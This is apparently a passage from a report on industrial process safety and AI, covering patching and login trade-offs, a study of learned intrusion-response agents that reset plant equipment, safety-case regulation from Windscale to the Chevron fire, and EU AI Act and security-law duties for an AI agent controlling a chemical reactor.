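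The trip fails on one demand in 200, a probability of 0.005. If an untested patch has a one in 100 chance of disabling the trip, the probability of failure rises to about 0.015, and the trip drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1. If testing reduces the chance of a disabling patch to one in 1,000, the probability of failure is about 0.006 and the trip stays in SIL 2. The danger of delaying the patch can't be quantified in the same way, because attacks have no stable frequency.

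The owner can make the delay less dangerous by locking the key switch and closing any connection that the attack would need. Meanwhile, engineers can try the patch on duplicate equipment. Booz Allen's *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* describes such laboratory tests, which check that fixing a vulnerability doesn't break functionality. Staff can patch the remote-access server the same day because it performs no safety function. The agent's server falls between these two cases, since a patch that delayed its messages could leave old setpoints in force. The fallback can run the reactor while staff test the patched server.

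Logins create a similar conflict. Many office systems lock an account for ten minutes after a few wrong passwords, to stop attackers from guessing. If both of the reactor's settings are wrong, the operator has only five minutes between the alarm and the trip, and people in a hurry mistype passwords. Part 3-3 of IEC 62443 therefore prohibits locking out accounts needed for essential functions, even temporarily. An account that never locks also helps intruders, so the owner should control access to each action separately. Anyone in the control room could trip the reactor with a hard-wired button, without logging in, while raising the trip limit would require two people and a key. The owner would lose some production if an intruder pressed the button, but the arrangement suits the reactor because stopping it is safe. A hospital's power supply would need a different arrangement because shutting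 it off could endanger patients.

Disconnecting the agent's server after staff find an intruder on it leaves the last two setpoints in force. If the intruder has already set them wrongly, the reactor keeps heating at 2 °C a minute with nobody in control of it. The reactor should therefore switch to the fallback automatically when it loses the agent's signal. Disconnecting a field controller is harder to do safely, because its local loops may keep running but operators can no longer see the process or correct it from the control room. The response plan should state for each device what its valves do when it loses its connection, and who has to be standing next to it.

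### An agent that can reboot the process

These decisions become harder when software makes them. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained agents to defend a small emulated plant with two operator stations, an engineering workstation, two controllers and two water tanks. Every 30 seconds, an agent receives six network packet counts and estimates how far an intruder has got. It can do nothing, reset one of the three computers, reset one tank's process, or reset everything. A reset reboots the equipment, renews its passwords and changes its network address. It can also briefly interrupt operations.

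The agent learns to keep its total penalty low. It receives 10 penalty points per 30-second period for each tank process that an attacker has corrupted, two for resetting a computer, three for resetting a process, and 12 for resetting everything. Le and Stadler compared their learned agents with a simpler rule that resets a process when the expected penalty for leaving it alone exceeds a threshold. If that threshold equals the three-point penalty for a reset, the rule resets a process whenever the estimated chance of corruption is above 30%.

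The best learned agent did better than this rule and almost as well as one that could see everything the attacker did. In *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, Pogorelec (2026) points out a limitation, which is that the agent relies on a model of how the attacker behaves to update its estimate. Le and Stadler did not study how well the agent would cope with other attacks or other plants, and they state that their work does not yet consider operational safety.

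That omission would matter immediately at the reactor. The agent sees packet counts but not temperatures, and the penalty for a process reset is three points whether the vessel is at 80 °C or 98 °C. Suppose a controller takes three minutes to reboot and its valves stay where they were. With both settings wrong, the reactor would heat up by 6 °C in that time. A reset that starts at 80 °C would end at 86 °C, but one that starts at 95 °C would trip the reactor. If the valves instead move to safe positions whenever the controller loses power, each reset amounts to an unplanned shutdown.

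Mistaken resets may be the larger problem. Le and Stadler tested each strategy in 20 episodes of 50 minutes against each of three attackers, so an attacker was always present. A real plant may go years without a serious intrusion, and the defending agent would make more than a million decisions a year. If it wrongly reset the process once in every 100,000 decisions, the reactor would have about ten needless resets a year. If a fifth of those came at a bad moment, they would add two dangerous events a year, which is the most the reactor is allowed when the operator's response is counted as a safeguard. A full reset also reboots the operator's screens, so that response would not count, and the limit would drop to one event every five years.

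Requiring a person's approval for every reset would prevent many of these mistakes. Forescout warns that defenders who need approval for every action may struggle to keep pace with automated attackers, and the 16-minute run supports that concern. But the defending agent doesn't have to act within minutes to keep the reactor safe, because the SIS does that. As long as no intruder can reach the SIS, the main harm from a slow response is lost production. If an intruder can reach it, closing that route matters much more than rebooting the ordinary controllers faster.

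The owner could therefore let the agent cut off remote connections and reset one operator station at a time, so that another always stays on. The agent could reset the controller only when the SIS's own sensor showed less than 84 °C, which leaves room for the 6 °C rise before the alarm point. At or above 84 °C, staff should trip the reactor first and reboot afterwards. Engineers would have to enforce these rules outside the agent, as they do for the agent that sets the feed and cooling.

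A successful reset can still cause trouble for the operator. In the attacks on water utilities, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*, the attackers changed controllers' network addresses and set passwords, and several companies could no longer see their equipment. The defending agent also changes addresses and passwords. Its emulated plant passes the new details to the computers that need them, but if that step failed at the reactor, the operator would lose sight of the equipment too. An attacker who understood the agent might also be able to make it interrupt the process without reaching a controller, by sending traffic that looked like an intrusion.

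## Who requires a safety case and who accepts it

The law where the plant is located determines whether the reactor's owner has to show anyone a safety case. Some regulators don't let a hazardous plant run until its operator has persuaded them that the risks are low enough. Others give operators a list of requirements and often check whether they were met only after an accident or a complaint.

If the law requires a yearly test of a reactor's trip, an owner who runs the test every January, with cold water in the pipes, has complied. If the law instead requires the owner to persuade a regulator that the trip works, an inspector can ask how a January test shows that it will work in August, when the water is warmer, and withhold agreement until the owner answers. This kind of regulation is expensive because inspectors must understand reactors well enough to ask such questions.

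Most countries combine a duty to persuade the regulator with a duty to meet set requirements. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2014) compares several national systems. It is a staff report from a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot fine anyone. British and Norwegian operators must persuade their regulators, but they must also at least match the standards and good practice those regulators publish. American rules let a company choose its own method of hazard analysis.

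### From Windscale to Piper Alpha

Britain first used safety cases for nuclear sites. After a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, Parliament made operators of commercial nuclear sites obtain a licence. Today's licence conditions require a written safety case for every stage from design to decommissioning.

Safety case requirements then spread to chemical plants after two accidents. On 1 June 1974, a cloud of cyclohexane exploded at Flixborough in England and killed 28 workers. Staff had bypassed one of the plant's reactors with a temporary pipe whose design had not been properly checked. Two years later, a plant at Seveso in Italy released dioxin over the surrounding area. The European Community responded in 1982 with the Seveso Directive, which Britain put into law in 1984.

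Those first British regulations required an operator to "describe" the plant's safety systems. Their 1999 replacement, the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH), required the operator to "demonstrate" that the systems were adequate. Under COMAH, the operator of the example reactor would have to show that an SIS trip at 100 °C prevents the runaway, not just state that the SIS trips at that temperature.

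The current directive, Seveso III, dates from 2012. Like COMAH, it applies only to sites that hold more than a set quantity of listed substances, so it may not cover a small reactor. Only the sites with the largest quantities have to write a safety report. British regulators interpret the duty to take "all measures necessary" as a duty to reduce risk to ALARP. They examine the report and must stop the plant from operating if its precautions are seriously deficient.

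Offshore rules go further because of the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform off the Scottish coast and killed 167 workers. The night crew had started a pump without knowing that maintenance workers had removed its relief valve. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry and made 106 recommendations in November 1990. He found that the operating company, Occidental, had no system for examining remote but potentially disastrous events, and he questioned the detailed prescriptive rules that then applied offshore.

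Cullen reasoned that equipment and human failures can combine in so many ways that "a major accident hardly ever repeats itself". A rule written after one accident may therefore do nothing to prevent the next. The inquiry recommended that operators assess hazards over a project's whole life, and offshore safety case regulations followed in 1992. The regulator must now formally accept an offshore operator's safety case before production starts. Cullen's reasoning applies well to the reactor's agent, because its most dangerous error is a combination of two settings that look harmless separately.

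### The Chevron fire and a rejected model

The United States instead has a Process Safety Management (PSM) standard, issued in 1992 by OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. It lists activities such as hazard analysis, incident investigation and employee training. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded in its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* that only two of the 14 elements in California's version of the standard contained any goal for reducing risk. Rafael Moure-Eraso, then the Board's chairperson, said in *CSB Releases Board Approved Regulatory Report on Chevron Refinery Fire* (2014) that American companies "have a default right to operate" and face penalties when accidents happen.

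On 6 August 2012, a corroded pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. The vapour cloud engulfed 19 employees, who all escaped without serious injury, and about 15,000 people sought medical treatment. Chevron's technical staff had recommended replacing the whole pipe with a more resistant metal, but after a review in 2006 the company applied the proposal to only a small section. The standard required a review but did not require Chevron to control the hazard under review, and the regulator never penalised the company for narrowing the proposal.

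The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *In Wake of Chevron 2012 Pipe Rupture and Fire in Bay Area* (2013) presents a staff proposal that California replace its rules with a safety-case regime like Britain's. Under that regime, a refinery would have to demonstrate that its risks were as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

According to BIC Magazine's *CSB throws out safety case regime for CA refineries*, the Western States Petroleum Association said the proposed changes could "inject a high level of complexity and confusion" into existing programmes. Other critics, including the legal scholar Rena Steinzor, feared that the regime would let industry regulate itself, because American agencies lacked the money and expertise to challenge a company's case. The Board's staff conceded that this criticism would be valid without a competent regulator, but replied that a local branch of the steelworkers'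 union already considered the existing system self-regulated. There was also an objection that the regime needs strong unions, and the staff answered that unions represented workers at 11 of California's 15 refineries.

On 15 January 2014 the Chemical Safety Board voted two to one to postpone its decision on the refinery recommendations. Mark Griffon and Beth Rosenberg formed the majority. Griffon wanted staff to answer questions about the model's effectiveness within 120 days, according to Richmond Confidential's *Chemical Safety Board moves to postpone vote on refinery recommendations* (2014). Rosenberg was "90 percent sure" that the country needed the new regime, KQED's *US Chemical Safety Board Delays Decision on Safety Regulations* (2014) reports. East Bay Express' *Feds Delay Safety Overhaul for Oil Refineries, Including Chevron’s Richmond Facility* quotes her as saying the delay was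 meant "to make the report stronger", though many newspapers took the vote as a rejection.

The Board eventually dropped the wholesale replacement and, in November 2014, unanimously approved a version that asked California to strengthen its existing standard with goals such as ALARP and a thorough review of each hazard analysis by technically competent regulators. California's new refinery rule took effect on 1 October 2017. Refineries must now study how their equipment corrodes or degrades, rank possible safeguards by effectiveness, and analyse whether existing safeguards work. The rule does not require the state to review the hazard analyses, though inspectors may ask for them. The Board accepted the rule as an adequate alternative in 2021 and closed a related recommendation on safety indicators in March 2026 (Messer, 2026, *Board Action Report*).

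California therefore requires more of what a safety case contains than it did in 2012, but a refinery's operator still does not have to convince anyone that the plant is safe before running it. The rule covers only refineries, so the example reactor would remain under the older standard.

### Whether these regimes reduce accidents

Griffon's question about effectiveness has no good answer. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's staff found only a few independent studies. One, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) commissioned and published in 1999, found that reported offshore accident rates fell from 1990 to 1994 and then rose slightly until 1997. The fall began before the safety case regulations of 1992. Drilling declined over the same years, and companies may have changed what they reported.

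The US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill found that from 2004 to 2009, offshore deaths per hour worked were more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both. The commission attributed the gap to differences in both culture and regulation, and nobody has separated their effects. Death rates also include everyday accidents such as falls, whereas safety cases mainly address rare disasters.

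Major refinery accidents are so rare that a decade of accident counts can't reliably show whether a safety law works. If each of California's 14 refineries had a major accident once in 50 years on average, and a new law halved that rate, the state would expect 1.4 major accidents in the next decade instead of 2.8. But even if the law had no effect, there would be a 23% chance of one accident or none, so a good decade could easily be luck. Three accidents would not prove that the law had failed, either.

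Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, accept that the empirical evidence for safety cases is weak. They add that the same is true of many software engineering methods, because good experiments are laborious and costly. The argument for these regimes therefore depends mostly on Cullen's reasoning and on cases like Chevron's, in which a company could comply with a rule and still leave the dangerous pipe in place.

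### Adding an AI controller

Giving an AI agent control of the reactor's feed and cooling changes the plant. Operators review changes before making them, under a procedure called management of change. The temporary pipe at Flixborough is the standard example of what can happen without such a review. What the owner must do and who has to agree depend on the regulatory regime.

| Regime | Before the agent takes control | Who has to agree |
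|---|---|---|
| British offshore rules | Revise the safety case if the change is material | The regulator must accept the revision |
| Seveso III and COMAH | Review the safety report, and update it if necessary, when the change could significantly affect major accidents | The operator informs the authority in advance, and the authority can stop the plant |
| US Process Safety Management | Record the technical basis and the effect on safety and health, and update procedures and training | Someone in the company authorises it |
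| British nuclear licence | Classify the modification by its possible effect on safety, and justify it | The operator's own reviewers, and the regulator for the most significant changes |

In every row, the operator is the first to decide how much the change matters. At the reactor, the agent changes how often the trip has to act, so the safety report should be revised. An operator could still leave the report as it was by describing the agent as one more piece of advanced process control, which plants have installed for decades.

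Retraining raises the same problem. The owner should treat each retrained model as a change, because it may set different flows on a hot day even if it still keeps the reactor within 2 °C of its target. A supplier might cite that temperature control to claim the American standard's exemption for a "replacement in kind", meaning a new part that meets the old part's specification.

Nuclear regulators have published the fullest official discussion of AI where the operator must persuade the regulator that a system is safe. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is expressly neither a set of requirements nor guidance. If one of the three regulators accepts an AI system, the other two may still reject a similar one.

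The regulators sort AI systems by how much a failure could affect safety or security and by how much the AI does without people. The most demanding category is for highly autonomous systems whose failure could have serious consequences, because nobody can check their outputs in time. An agent like the reactor's would probably fall into this category on a nuclear site. Either the AI has to work properly, or more robust equipment has to cope when it doesn't.

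An AI system that seems harmless can also affect safety. In the regulators' example, an AI recommends less maintenance on a power station's turbines. The turbines then trip more often, which shuts down the nuclear reactor more often and puts extra demands on its protection system. An operator who looked only at the turbines would miss the effect on the reactor.

No standard covers an AI adviser in a nuclear control room, so the regulators suggest a gap analysis. The operator collects the existing standards for control rooms, software and safety functions, identifies what they fail to cover because the system uses AI, and finds another way to control the risks in those gaps. The regulators also recommend the simplest technology that will do the job, which may not involve AI.

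The three regulators state that no method currently exists to quantify an AI component's probability of failure. This is slightly overstated for a controller such as the reactor's agent, since three years of running an unchanged model without a dangerous error would support a limit of one such error a year. But an operator asking for permission to start has no such record, so the regulators' practical advice to rely on output limits and independent equipment around the AI is sound.

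### The European rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on "high-risk" systems, covering risk management, data quality, records, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards weren't ready. It also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime, so which law and date apply now depends on the equipment.

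| What the AI is | Law | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic or in critical digital infrastructure | AI Act, Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| A safety component of pressure equipment, or of equipment for explosive atmospheres, that needs outside assessment | AI Act, Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2028 |
| A safety component of a machine | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027, with the new AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |

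The first row does not include chemical manufacturing. On a gas network, the agent would be high-risk if it counted as a safety component. At a chemical reactor, it would be high-risk only if it were a safety component of a covered product that needs outside assessment, such as certain pressure vessels.

The definition of a safety component is open to argument. A supplier could point out that the agent exists to save steam and water, and that the amended Act excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation. But the Act's next paragraph includes any system whose failure "would endanger health and safety", and an agent that can heat a vessel by 2 °C a minute seems to fit. The supplier would answer that the trip prevents harm, and the owner would reply that the trip fails on one demand in 200. It is unclear from the Act's text which of them is right.

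European Commission guidelines may narrow the definition for critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft covers only AI that directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, not systems that only inform, optimise or provide cybersecurity. On a gas network, an AI that detected leaks and closed valves would be high-risk, while one that set the pressures to save energy might not be, even if its mistakes could do more damage. The draft came out in May 2026, two months before the amended definition, so the final guidelines may differ.

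Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes an exemption that lets suppliers keep selling a type and model that was on the market before the deadline, as long as its design does not change significantly. This gives suppliers a reason not to improve an old agent, but it also keeps the agent's operating record valid for longer.

The Machinery Regulation already requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Wolny and colleagues point out that this wording covers systems that keep learning in use, but not a model that its developer trained and then froze. A frozen model could still need outside assessment for other reasons. The Omnibus obliges the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that their effect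 will depend on how the Commission writes them.

None of this requires anyone to produce a safety case. Wolny and colleagues, who include staff of two German federal authorities, observe that neither the AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation contains an argument for why meeting its requirements would make a machine safe. They suggest that manufacturers use safety cases to fill this gap, but say this is rare in the machinery industry.

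The next international standard may not change that. Wolny and colleagues found no place for safety cases in either TR 5469, the technical report that sorts AI by its role in safety functions, or its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing TS 22440 together, in three parts that cover requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC's description of its scope includes conventional safety functions that protect an AI-controlled system, which is the arrangement at the reactor. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part in May 2024. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period on a committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, so that part still had several stages to go.

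### What security law requires

European security law specifies more clearly who must do what. The NIS2 directive requires organisations in listed sectors, including energy and chemicals, to manage their cyber risks and to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of products with digital elements, which would normally include the agent's supplier. Their duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting began in September 2026, and most of their other duties, including secure design and security updates, start in December 2027. Certification to IEC 62443 is generally voluntary, but a customer can require it in a contract.

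An owner and a supplier could meet all three without showing that the agent's permitted setpoints keep the reactor cool. Similarly, under the Omnibus, a high-risk AI system that satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, but the supplier still has to show separately that the system is accurate and robust, and that people can oversee it.

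### Who owns the argument

At most plants, three companies would hold parts of the evidence. The vendor knows how it trained the agent and where the agent failed in simulation. The integrator, which connects the agent to the control system, knows how the limits and the fallback work. The operator has the heat calculations, the trip tests and the drill records.

Under a safety-case regime, the operator has to make the safety argument, because British law gives the duty to those who create the risk or have most control over it. The AI Act instead puts most of its duties on the "provider", normally the company that developed the system. If an integrator or operator changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system in a way that makes it high-risk, they become the provider and take over those duties.

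The Omnibus makes it easier for the new provider to get the evidence. The original provider must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing, and can be fined for refusing. But this duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one, so a cautious vendor could avoid it by saying so in every manual. If the reactor's agent isn't high-risk, the Act gives the owner no such rights, and the owner depends on the purchase contract.

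The contract should therefore require the vendor to give the owner the information about the model that the safety case needs, including failures at other customers' plants. The vendor may resist sharing these failures because those customers will want confidentiality, but it can usually describe a failure without naming the plant.

Even with good contracts, the vendor, integrator and operator can each document their part accurately and still miss a hazard. Suppose the vendor's manual states that the agent was trained with cooling water of up to 25 °C. The integrator's report states that the fallback restores cooling in three minutes, which engineers measured in April. The operator's records show that the river reaches 30 °C in July. Nobody has measured how long the fallback takes with water that warm. If it takes eight minutes, a double error would bring the process to the trip point.

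The vendor has never seen the river records, and the integrator left the site in May. Only the operator has all three documents, and its staff work beside the vessel, so the operator should own the whole argument, however the law assigns responsibility for its parts. The operator should name one person with the authority to order another fallback test in July and to keep the agent switched off until someone has done it.
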